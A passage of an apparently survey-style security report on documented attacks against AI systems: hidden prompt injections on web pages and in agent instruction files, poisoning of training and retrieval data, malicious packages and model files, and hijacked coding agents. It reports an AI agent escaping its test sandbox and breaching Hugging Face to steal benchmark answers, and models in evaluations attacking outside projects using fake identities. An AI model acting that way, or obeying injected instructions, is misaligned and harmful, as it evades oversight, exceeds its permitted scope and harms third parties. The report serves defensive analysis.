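Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The total in Khodayari and colleagues' study had changed more slowly. Of the archived pages with an instruction in October 2025, 93% already had one three months earlier. The two figures could both be right if malicious pages are a small, fast-growing share of all pages with instructions, though a small category can also jump by chance.

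Security companies that sell protection against these attacks describe the same web in more alarming terms. Sewani lists ten payloads (the text of an attack) and files one under theft of API keys, the codes that give a program access to a service. That payload also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a word that usually refers to the hidden answer in a hacking competition. Another instructs the model to refuse to discuss the page and offer a poem about corn. A third, which Sewani calls the most technically sophisticated, sits under a comment labelled "AI funnies". Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two companies' reports, says neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani argues that templates shared across sites suggest organised tooling, but they could also come from people copying jokes.

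*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, examines pages that the company's products flagged. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 rates severity by the harm an instruction would do if it worked, so a one-line order to delete a database counts as critical even if its author was joking.

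It also found that 37.8% of instructions were in visible text, a far larger share than in the academic study. Part of the gap probably comes from that study's many header matches and its broad definition of concealment.

Findings from the company reports can't simply be added together, because some overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani describe the same page, which contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through a PayPal link. Unit 42's example of the "cabbage" order has the same wording as one in Khodayari and colleagues' collection.

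### A scam page written for an AI reviewer

One of Unit 42's cases is clearly criminal. In December 2025 the team reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the page. One passage claimed that a compliance team had already validated the content and repeated the word "APPROVED".

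The scammer hid the message in many different ways:

- Some copies had a font size of zero, sat far outside the visible page, or used white text on a white background.
- Others contained invisible characters or look-alike letters from other alphabets, so that a filter looking for English phrases would not match them.
- A script decoded one copy only after a delay, by which time a quick scan might have finished.
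- Further copies repeated the order in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew, or imitated the data format in which a checking program might record its verdict.

Labels in the code, such as "Layer 1", suggest that the scammer was working through a list of known tricks. Someone who knew how the reviewer read pages would need only one of them. Using two dozen makes up for not knowing this, and it takes almost no effort because the scammer controls the whole page. This is more like a phisher cropping or blurring a logo than a researcher optimising a single input.

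This case matches the research threat model better than the other evidence from web scans. The attacker has a criminal goal and no inside access, and combines published techniques. Unit 42 called it the first reported real-world example of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

### Payment traps and toolkits

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two campaigns in which criminals also drew readers to their pages. The first used a fake documentation site for a Python library, filled with terms that a programmer or coding agent might search for after an error. Hidden text blamed the error on a missing licence key, priced at $3, and gave a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. After a crypto payment, the site displayed a fake key. The visible page tried to sell the same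 key to human developers.

Zscaler, a security company, built an agent that could browse and pay, set no spending limit, and tested it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A count of models can't be compared with a percentage of trials, but the result shows that the low rates in the summary tests may not carry over to a targeted trap. Paying a small fee to clear an error looks like part of the user's task, unlike an instruction to print "cabbage".

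The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to rank it as the authoritative source. In Zscaler's tests, no model was fooled when the agent also saw the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

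Zscaler connected the first campaign to ten GitHub repositories, under one account, that link to similar sites. One of those sites, which tries to make agents buy running shoes, is also among Unit 42's 12 examples. So at least some of the payment traps that the two companies reported separately probably come from one source.

Criminals have also begun selling tools to make such traps. *Notes from Underground* (July 2026), by the email security company Proofpoint, found generators for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. A calendar invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before anyone accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the day may read it. One sample invitation contained an instruction for the assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instruction. Proofpoint doubted that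 another sample, a PDF with a command hidden in its code, would work as its seller intended.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive also reported on the toolkits in August. Both accounts draw on Proofpoint's findings, so they are not separate evidence. An advertisement shows that a seller expects buyers, but not that anyone has bought the tool or used it successfully.

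### From the 2023 paper to real use

Khodayari and colleagues cite *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues that showed how indirect prompt injection could compromise real applications. They also cite work from the same year that proposed using the technique defensively, by hiding instructions in online surveys to stop people from answering them with ChatGPT.

Site owners and pranksters adopted the idea quickly. The team looked up older copies of its pages in the Internet Archive. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from around October 2024, 66% already contained an instruction, less than two years after the 2023 paper. Adoption may have been even faster, because the check missed pages that had dropped their instructions before October 2025.

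Reports of attempts to gain something came later. By July 2025 newspapers were reporting that scientists had hidden text in their papers to win favourable AI reviews. In August, Fogel and Lisichkin (2025) wrote in *Anatomy of an Indirect Prompt Injection* that the techniques were becoming more precise as organisations connected models to sensitive data. The advertising scam followed in December 2025, two to three years after the paper, and the toolkits were on sale by July 2026. These are the dates when somebody noticed each use, so criminals may have started earlier.

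The order makes sense because adding a line to one's own website is free, even if it never works. A thief needs an agent that can pay or send files, and a reason to target it instead of a person. Google says that AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. It expects attacks to grow now that the systems are more capable and attackers are automating their own work. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change because deceiving people is still profitable. Even so, the delay is short compared with the one for gradient-based attacks on images, which have produced very few documented cases of real harm in more than a decade.

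### What the scans miss

A phrase search finds only wording that the searchers already know to look for. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their instances try to override the model's task, but most of their search terms were variations on such orders, so the result partly reflects the search. The search could miss a trap that presents a payment as the solution to an error, because that trap needs no suspicious phrase. The team also warns that it may have missed instructions that were heavily disguised or in other languages, and treats its count as a minimum.

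Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, so it excludes most social media. Google knows of prompt injections on social media but has left them for a separate study. A scan of a page's source can also miss text that a script decodes later, as in the scam advertisement. A criminal could evade scans by showing the instruction only to AI agents, much as many phishing sites keep scanners out.

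None of these web scans covers email, shared documents or calendars, where an attacker can choose the recipient instead of waiting for an agent to visit. If the toolkits work, much of the serious activity could happen there.

A scan can find instructions but can't show whether any model has read them. Zscaler found payments to the cryptocurrency address listed on the fake documentation site, but they were larger than the amount the site requested, so they may have come from an earlier scam. Confirmed victims appear instead in case reports about hijacked assistants and coding agents.

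## Compromises of the software, data and preprocessing around the model

Confirmed victims are much easier to find when the attacker bypasses the model. An attacker who wants a company's passwords or computing power can tamper with a package the company installs, or look for a server it has left open. Both methods have worked repeatedly against the software AI developers use.

### Three Python packages

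Python programmers install much of their software from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of packages that anyone can add to. The installer pip fetches a package along with everything it depends on, so one command can bring in code from dozens of strangers.

PyTorch is a widely used library for building neural networks. In December 2022 its nightly version, a test build released daily, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. Somebody published a different package under the same name on PyPI, and pip gives PyPI priority. According to PyTorch (2022), anyone who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and December 30 received the fake package.

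The impostor package copied the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory, and the SSH keys that log the user into other machines. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more and sent the copied data out inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups a computer makes to find an address. It ran only when a program explicitly loaded the package, which PyTorch does not do by default, so some people who installed it probably lost nothing. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI with a dummy package. The attacker had to know the name of one dependency and one detail of how pip works, but nothing about machine learning.

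In December 2024 an attacker got malicious code into Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images with a family of models called YOLO. The maintainers built each release automatically on GitHub, and PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first two bad versions to the cache, a store of files that the build process reuses. The public source code stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. When a program created a YOLO model, the added code downloaded and ran cryptocurrency-mining software, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

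After the maintainers removed both versions, the attacker published two more with an old access token that nobody had revoked. According to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first version was available for about 12 hours, the second for one and the third for about eight. The attacker needed to understand how GitHub builds software but did not need to know any machine learning. The victims used machine learning, so many of them probably had powerful processors worth stealing time on.

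LiteLLM lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface, so the machines that run it tend to have access keys for several AI providers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain how this happened in *Security Townhall Updates*. The company's release process included Trivy, a security scanner, and always fetched its latest version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. The scanner could read all the passwords for publishing LiteLLM because they were stored as ordinary environment variables in the environment it shared with the rest of the release process.

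The malicious versions searched for SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for cloud services and for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage their servers. They sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Customers who ran the company's official container image were not affected, because the image specified an exact older version of each package.

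### How many people installed it?

Even for this well-documented attack, the basic numbers disagree.

| Who counted | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's maintainers | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Daniel Hnyk, from PyPI's download data | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's staff | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The second row comes from Willison (2026), in *25th March 2026*, and the third from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Hnyk's count works out at about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780, so they disagree mainly about how long the packages were available. PyPI's timing is safer to use because its staff took the packages down.

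The number of downloads can also differ from the number of victims. Automated build systems may install a package many times a day, so one company could account for hundreds of downloads. But a single installation on a build server can expose a whole organisation's passwords. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched whatever version was newest.

Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that people noticed the attack because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro sells security software, but its point that better-written malware could have gone on collecting passwords is hard to dispute.

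Much larger figures appeared in August 2026. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes a leaked archive of 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were data from build servers linked to 2,488 business domains. It also reports one company's estimate that the attack may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines. That estimate is suspiciously close to the number of files in the archive, and if it came from there, it is a count of files, not pipelines. The stolen material also may not all have come from the LiteLLM compromise, since Datadog Security Labs describes a campaign that had already moved through Trivy and several other software projects before it reached PyPI.

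Attackers can use stolen publishing tokens to tamper with more packages, which can lead to further thefts. They can also use stolen AI keys to run models at the victim's expense. Some malicious packages send instructions to the victim's own coding agent.

### Servers that accept commands from anyone

Ray is a framework that spreads AI work over many machines. Its users submit jobs through an interface that, by design, did not check who was submitting them. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the flaw as disputed because Ray's developer, Anyscale, says the software is not meant for use outside a tightly controlled network. Many users ran it on servers open to the internet anyway, and anyone who found one of these servers could run commands on it.

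The security company Oligo found attackers doing this and published the evidence in March 2024. The earliest trace in its report, *ShadowRay*, is from September 5, 2023, so some intruders may have had access for almost seven months. The dispute helped them because many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws.

Oligo reported that the servers exposed a lot of sensitive data, including database passwords, keys for OpenAI and Stripe accounts, and private SSH keys. Less is confirmed about what the attackers did. They installed cryptocurrency miners, copied password files, and opened connections that let them keep giving commands. Oligo also valued the machines that attackers might have compromised at almost a billion dollars, but this is not an estimate of losses. The most expensive type of machine cost $858,480 a year to rent, so renting about 1,200 of them for a year would reach that total.

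These intruders could have stolen or altered the models on some of the servers. An attacker with that much access is among the strongest in the research literature, but the ones Oligo caught used it to mine cryptocurrency. That doesn't rule out model theft, which would leave fewer traces than a miner running at full speed.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* attributed the attacks to misconfigured clusters and offered a tool for checking them. But in November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a new campaign and more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand. Some of these servers were decoys set up by researchers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised.

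The new attackers first sent thousands of servers a harmless command to contact an address the attackers controlled. Any server that did so was vulnerable. They then used Ray's scheduling feature to start a miner on every machine in a cluster. They limited the miners to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, and shut down rival gangs' miners. Comments in their code suggest that a language model wrote some of it. GitLab, which hosted the code, deleted their account on November 5. They had moved to GitHub by November 10, and when GitHub removed that copy a week later, they replaced it the same day. The attack required a working knowledge of Ray, which is software for managing computers, but no knowledge of how models learn.

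Attackers have also exploited newer tools for building agents. Flowise lets people assemble an agent from ready-made parts, and a flaw in it allowed outsiders to run their own code. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that the security company VulnCheck saw the first exploitation on its decoy servers, all of it from a single internet address. It was the third Flowise flaw that attackers had exploited. The decoys show that someone tried to use the flaw, but the number of real victims is unknown. VulnCheck counted 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations on the internet, but these are only possible targets.

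*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) examined 854 machine learning software repositories and found that the most frequent flaws were denial of service, poor checking of inputs, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. All three occur in every kind of software. According to the paper, traditional attacks draw on skill with operating systems, networks and deceiving people, while attacks specific to machine learning also draw on data science. The attacks on packages and servers described so far needed only the traditional skills.

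### Model files that run code

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, but opening a model file can be dangerous. One common format, Python's pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and those instructions can include running any command on the machine that opens the file.

In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious functions on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One opened a connection that would have given an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. JFrog said researchers might have uploaded it, since the address it connected to belonged to a research network. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two models whose files were deliberately damaged. The malicious instructions came before the damaged part, so they still ran when the files were loaded, and Hugging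 Face's scanner did not flag the files.

Neither report identified a victim. The attack also differs from the backdoors that researchers study, in which the model's numbers contain the hidden behaviour. Here the model may work perfectly, and the harm is to the computer. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and descriptive data, which removes this danger but would not prevent a backdoor in the numbers.

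### An intruder that was itself under test

Datasets can run code too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code inside the company by exploiting the software that processes uploads. The intruder collected passwords for the company's cloud services and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had done it, but not which model the agent used.

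The agent turned out to be one that OpenAI had been testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to find and exploit flaws in software. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary of Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or nearly three a minute for four and a half days.

The agent first escaped its test environment through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with packages, one of its few routes to the internet. It took over a sandbox at another company and worked from there. It then exploited Hugging Face's dataset processor in two ways. It used a data file that referred to other files on the server, so that reading the dataset returned the server's passwords. It also used a template, which is text with blanks for the program to fill in, containing code that the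 program executed.

The intruder read five customer datasets, all apparently related to the benchmark's challenges and solutions, and some search query records. Hugging Face infers from the logs that the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test, and the choice of datasets fits that explanation well.

The attacker used ordinary break-in methods, though very persistently. But it was not trying to harm the victim, and its operator had not chosen the victim, a combination that is much less common in research on machine learning security. When Hugging Face's staff submitted the attack commands to commercial language models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the team used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

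OpenAI's agent may not be an isolated case. The UK's AI Security Institute built simulated hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to put malicious code into an outside open-source project in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none. Some runs included fake identities and harmless contributions sent first to win the maintainers' trust.

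These rates do not predict how the model would behave in ordinary use, because the team had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. The team also suspects that the model behaved worse partly because it recognised the simulation. Clearer instructions reduced the problem. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most trouble, the model attacked outside targets or took similar unsanctioned steps in 26 of 50 runs. After the team added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the model did so in 4 of 49.

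### Poisoning in experiments

Tampering with training data does require some idea of how models learn, though perhaps less than one would think. Large image training sets are usually lists of web addresses with captions, since copies of the images would take too much space. Whoever trains a model downloads the images, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put up different images.

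Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out the price in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. For $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million:

```
400,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,000 images
$60 / 40,000         = $0.0015 per image
```

Carlini and Terzis showed that poisoning 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in a model that learns from images and captions. Researchers later bought some of the domains that hosted pictures for such datasets. They served no harmful pictures, but received requests from people downloading the datasets. Publishing a digital fingerprint of each original picture would expose a swap, but would also cause pictures that a site had merely resized to be rejected.

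The same paper describes a way to poison text. Wikipedia releases complete copies of itself on a predictable schedule. If a vandal edits a page just before a copy is made, the copy keeps the bad version even if a volunteer corrects the page an hour later. The team estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents in this way if nobody had taken other precautions.

Most poisoning research measures the attacker's task as a share of the training data, and Grosse and colleagues' survey suggested that attackers could not poison the usual 10–30% at most companies. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, argues that a share is the wrong measure for language models. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters,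 and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. To plant a backdoor, they added documents to the text in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

The backdoor did not form reliably with 100 such documents, but it formed with 250 in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or roughly 420,000 of 260 billion tokens. Almost anyone could publish 250 documents, whereas an attacker who needed even 0.1% of the training text would have to write about 155,000 of the same length.

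This differs from an attack on a product in two ways. A page on the web may never get into a developer's training set, since developers filter and sample what they collect. Printing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. The study left open whether the same small number would work for much bigger models, or for a behaviour more useful to an attacker, such as writing flawed code.

Poisoning a retrieval store, the collection of documents that a product searches for passages to give the model, is easier still because the attacker doesn't have to interfere with training. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) added passages with two parts. The first part made the search return the passage, and repeating the expected question was enough to do this. The second stated the attacker's wrong answer. Adding five passages per question to a collection of millions produced that answer about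 90% of the time. The attacker has to guess the question and be able to add documents, but the simple version takes no technical knowledge of the model.

### Poisoning in practice

Few real cases are documented. The clearest is still Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016. Twitter users needed no skill to make it post abuse once they discovered that it would learn from or repeat what they sent it.

Elie Bursztein of Google described in 2018 how groups of spammers had tried something similar on Gmail, reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" in the hope that the filter would learn from the reports. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. They were certainly malicious and aimed at the training data, but he did not say that any had got much spam through.

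A third case is more ambiguous. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to generate many slightly different versions of one file and uploaded them to a site where antivirus companies share samples. Some versions didn't run, but antivirus products still labelled them as ransomware. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, classifies the case as data poisoning, though the uploader's purpose is unknown.

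That leaves one confirmed case of outsiders maliciously changing a deployed model's behaviour through the data it learned from, one confirmed series of attempts with no known effect, and one doubtful case. The sabotage by labellers reported in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey would be another, but the report was anonymous and nobody can check it. There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a deployed language model through its training data, whether by expired domains or any other route.

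That zero is weaker evidence than it would be for ransomware, because ransomware victims receive a ransom demand, whereas a working backdoor does nothing until its owner uses the trigger. It seems safe to say that poisoning of this kind isn't a common way to make money, but it is much less certain that no government has tried it.

People have also contaminated training data on purpose for reasons that are hard to call criminal. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, alters a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing. Artists use it to punish companies that take their work without asking. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. Its users don't need to understand the method because the program applies it for them. Nobody has shown that it has damaged a commercial model.

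Attempts to influence what assistants retrieve are more common. A network of websites known as Pravda, which has very few human readers, republishes Russian propaganda in dozens of languages, by one estimate more than three million articles a year. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year found the claims in only 5% of answers and links to the network in 8%, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The study attributed this more to gaps in the available information than to successful manipulation. NewsGuard had built its test around claims the network was known to spread, which probably explains much of the difference.

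Businesses do it too. In February 2026 Microsoft described companies that put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already typed in, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant obeyed, the instruction would go into its memory and could affect later, unrelated answers. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Writing one takes a sentence of English. It is not known how often the assistants complied. The companies' motive was promotion, as it was for many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages.

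### Pictures that change when they shrink

Most image models accept pictures of one fixed size, so software shrinks larger ones first. A fast way to do this is to keep some of the pixels and ignore the rest. Take a row of eight pixels, all light (200 on a scale where 0 is black), that must shrink to two. Suppose that the program keeps the first and the fifth. An attacker who blackens only those two gets this:

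```
Original row:     0  200  200  200    0  200  200  200
Keep 1st and 5th: 0                   0
```

The row was mostly light and is now completely black. The effect is stronger in two dimensions. Shrinking a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 this way keeps one pixel in 16, so an attacker who controls 6.25% of the pixels controls the model's entire input. A person looking at the full-sized picture may notice a little speckling. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, where shrinking a picture of sheep could turn it into a picture of a wolf, and showed that it worked against image services run by Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

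The attacker needs to know the model's input size and the shrinking method, and can find both by sending test pictures. They don't need to know anything else about the model, because it correctly describes the picture it receives. Training the model better therefore wouldn't protect against the attack, but changing the shrinking method would. If the program averages each group of four pixels, the row above becomes 150 and 150, which is still light, and an attacker would have to alter so many pixels that the change would be obvious.

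The attack became relevant again with language models that accept images, because the hidden picture can now contain written instructions. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several Google products, including the command-line version of Gemini. The user saw a harmless picture, while the model received a shrunken version in which text appeared. In one test the text made the assistant send the user's calendar data to another address, helped by a setting that let it use its tools without asking first. Showing the user the picture that the model will receive would defeat the attack.

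No criminal is publicly known to have used an image-scaling attack in the seven years since the first paper on the technique. The most likely reason is that simpler tricks exploit the same weakness: the model's input differs from what the person sees. The phishers with the doctored QR codes and the scammer with the white-on-white text did not have to calculate pixel values.

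## Hijacked assistants and coding agents

The tampered packages in the previous section mostly stole passwords with ordinary code. An agent gives attackers another route, because anyone who can steer it can use the permissions its owner gave it. Few cases with real attackers are public, and their outcomes varied widely.

### A Morse code message and a cryptocurrency wallet

In May 2026 somebody stole cryptocurrency by posting on the social network X. Grok, the chatbot on X, answers posts there, and an agent called Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions. The attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. The translation was an order to send 3 billion DRB tokens to a particular wallet. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as a genuine command and sent the tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000.

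The attacker sold the tokens immediately. According to Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, about 80% of the money came back, but only after holders of the currency found out who the attacker was.

Of the attacks in this section, this one most closely matches the threat model in research on indirect injection. An outsider who could only write text set out to hijack a tool and succeeded. The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain. According to Zealynx, a company that sells security services, Bankr's founder confirmed that an earlier version of the bot refused transfers triggered by Grok's replies, and that the launched version lacked this rule. The rule would have stopped the theft however the attacker disguised the order.

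### From an issue title to a tampered release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an assistant, running Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests ("issues") that people file on its GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could take it over and reported this on January 1. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, and Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) together show what the assistant could do:

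- run shell commands, which in practice means any program
- read, write, edit and search files
- fetch web pages and search the web
- read the repository and write to its issues, using a restricted GitHub token
- use Cline's access key for Anthropic's models
- read and add to the build cache, which GitHub's automated jobs share

Anybody with a GitHub account could start the assistant by opening an issue, and the software pasted the issue's title straight into its prompt.

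According to Bargury's (2026) reconstruction in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the real attack came on January 28. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own opened an issue whose long title contained an instruction for the assistant to install a helper tool before continuing. Installing the tool ran a script that the model had no chance to inspect. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

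The script could not publish anything itself, but it could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate files, then put tampered ones in their place. Cline's nightly job, which builds and publishes a test version, loaded files from the same cache and held the passwords for publishing. Those passwords also worked for the main product.

Cline did not act on Khan's report until he published it on February 9. It then removed the assistant within 30 minutes and replaced the passwords, except the one for npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, where it deleted the wrong password. On February 17 somebody used the surviving password to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The version was available for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), at the security company StepSecurity, counted roughly 4,000 downloads.

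| Step | What allowed it | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text reaches the assistant | Any GitHub user could start it | Letting only maintainers start it |
| The assistant runs the attacker's script | Unrestricted shell commands | Allowing only file reading and a few GitHub commands |
| Tampered files reach the nightly job | A cache shared by every job | Release jobs that don't use the cache |
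| The attacker can publish the main product | Test passwords with full publishing rights | Separate accounts and package names for test versions |
| The tampered version appears | A stolen password that still worked | Deleting the right password |

Letting only maintainers start the assistant would have defeated its purpose of handling strangers' reports. Taking away the shell would have stopped the attack at the second step and left the assistant useful. The model would still have read the attacker's title and might have mislabelled an issue or posted a silly comment. Cline had restricted the GitHub token, but the shell also gave the assistant access to the cache. No setting listed this access as a permission, because GitHub gives it to every job in a repository.

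People who installed the bad version got an agent they hadn't asked for, which is a mild harm. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. The same account had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier, and it attacked Cline by copying tests Khan had been running on a public copy of the project. On February 10, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline passwords, including one for a marketplace that distributes the code editor version of Cline. If this was true, the attacker could have sent malware to many developers and chose not to.

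### Malware that started the victims' own AI tools

The attackers who tampered with Nx in August 2025 were less restrained. Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, has about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the maintainers' own account, describes a break-in much like Cline's. The attackers put commands in the title of a proposed code change, and a badly written script in an automated job ran them without any model reading the title. The job's token could change the whole repository because Nx still had a GitHub default from before February 2023. The attackers used the token to steal the npm password, and malicious versions of Nx were available for four hours.

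Those versions collected passwords and access tokens with ordinary code and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. They also checked whether the victim had the command-line tools for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, they started the tool with its approval questions switched off and gave it a prompt to list files that might hold secrets. The malware entered its prompt where the user would normally type, so it didn't have to hide an instruction in a document.

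The AI tools often failed at this job. GitGuardian (2025), which searches GitHub for leaked passwords, found that only 95 of the 366 machines where the malware tried it (26%) produced the list. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* breaks down the failures in its own sample:

- Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. One version of the prompt told the tool that it was an authorised penetration tester, someone hired to find weaknesses by breaking in, and this wording led to refusals.
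- Gemini's default setting, which keeps it inside the current project folder, blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Turning off the approval questions did not lift this limit.
- Some tools had no credit, lacked a working login, or required the user to approve the option that skips approvals.
- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

Wiz, a cloud security company, found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI search leaked, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000 valid secrets. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, at least 6,700 of them by Wiz's count and 10,767 by GitGuardian's. The losses were serious, but nearly all of the damage would have happened without the AI tools.

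Attackers may still have reasons to try again. Wiz says that a search written as a prompt is flexible and may escape detection. A third of victims had an AI tool installed according to GitGuardian, or about half according to Wiz, and the share has probably grown since.

### Two attacks that failed

In July 2025 an attacker tampered with Amazon Q's extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the build system. The attacker used the token to add code to the public repository, and the next release automatically included that code.

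The code contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, including storage, servers and user accounts. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt described this as "cleaning" the system. AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from running. The attack therefore reached customers without harming them, and it is unknown whether the model would have followed the prompt.

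In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a second failure, involving a file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for a file with this name in the folder where they start and follow it as the project's instructions. This file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but near the end it included an instruction to install a known malware package. Forever, which sells monitoring for agents, blocked the installation before any code ran.

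Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, so a malicious site is a plausible source, but Forever did not find one. About half of the customers in its data had run a coding agent in that folder.

Forever argues that AI companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. But companies could change the design so that agents ignore instruction files in any folder that websites can write to, with little inconvenience to people who keep their projects elsewhere.

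Other attackers target the editor that the agent runs in. Google Cloud describes a settings file, packaged as a coding challenge, that caused attacker code to run when someone opened the project. This attack does not require a model. Google linked the file to an attacker group it tracks.

### Flaws that researchers found first

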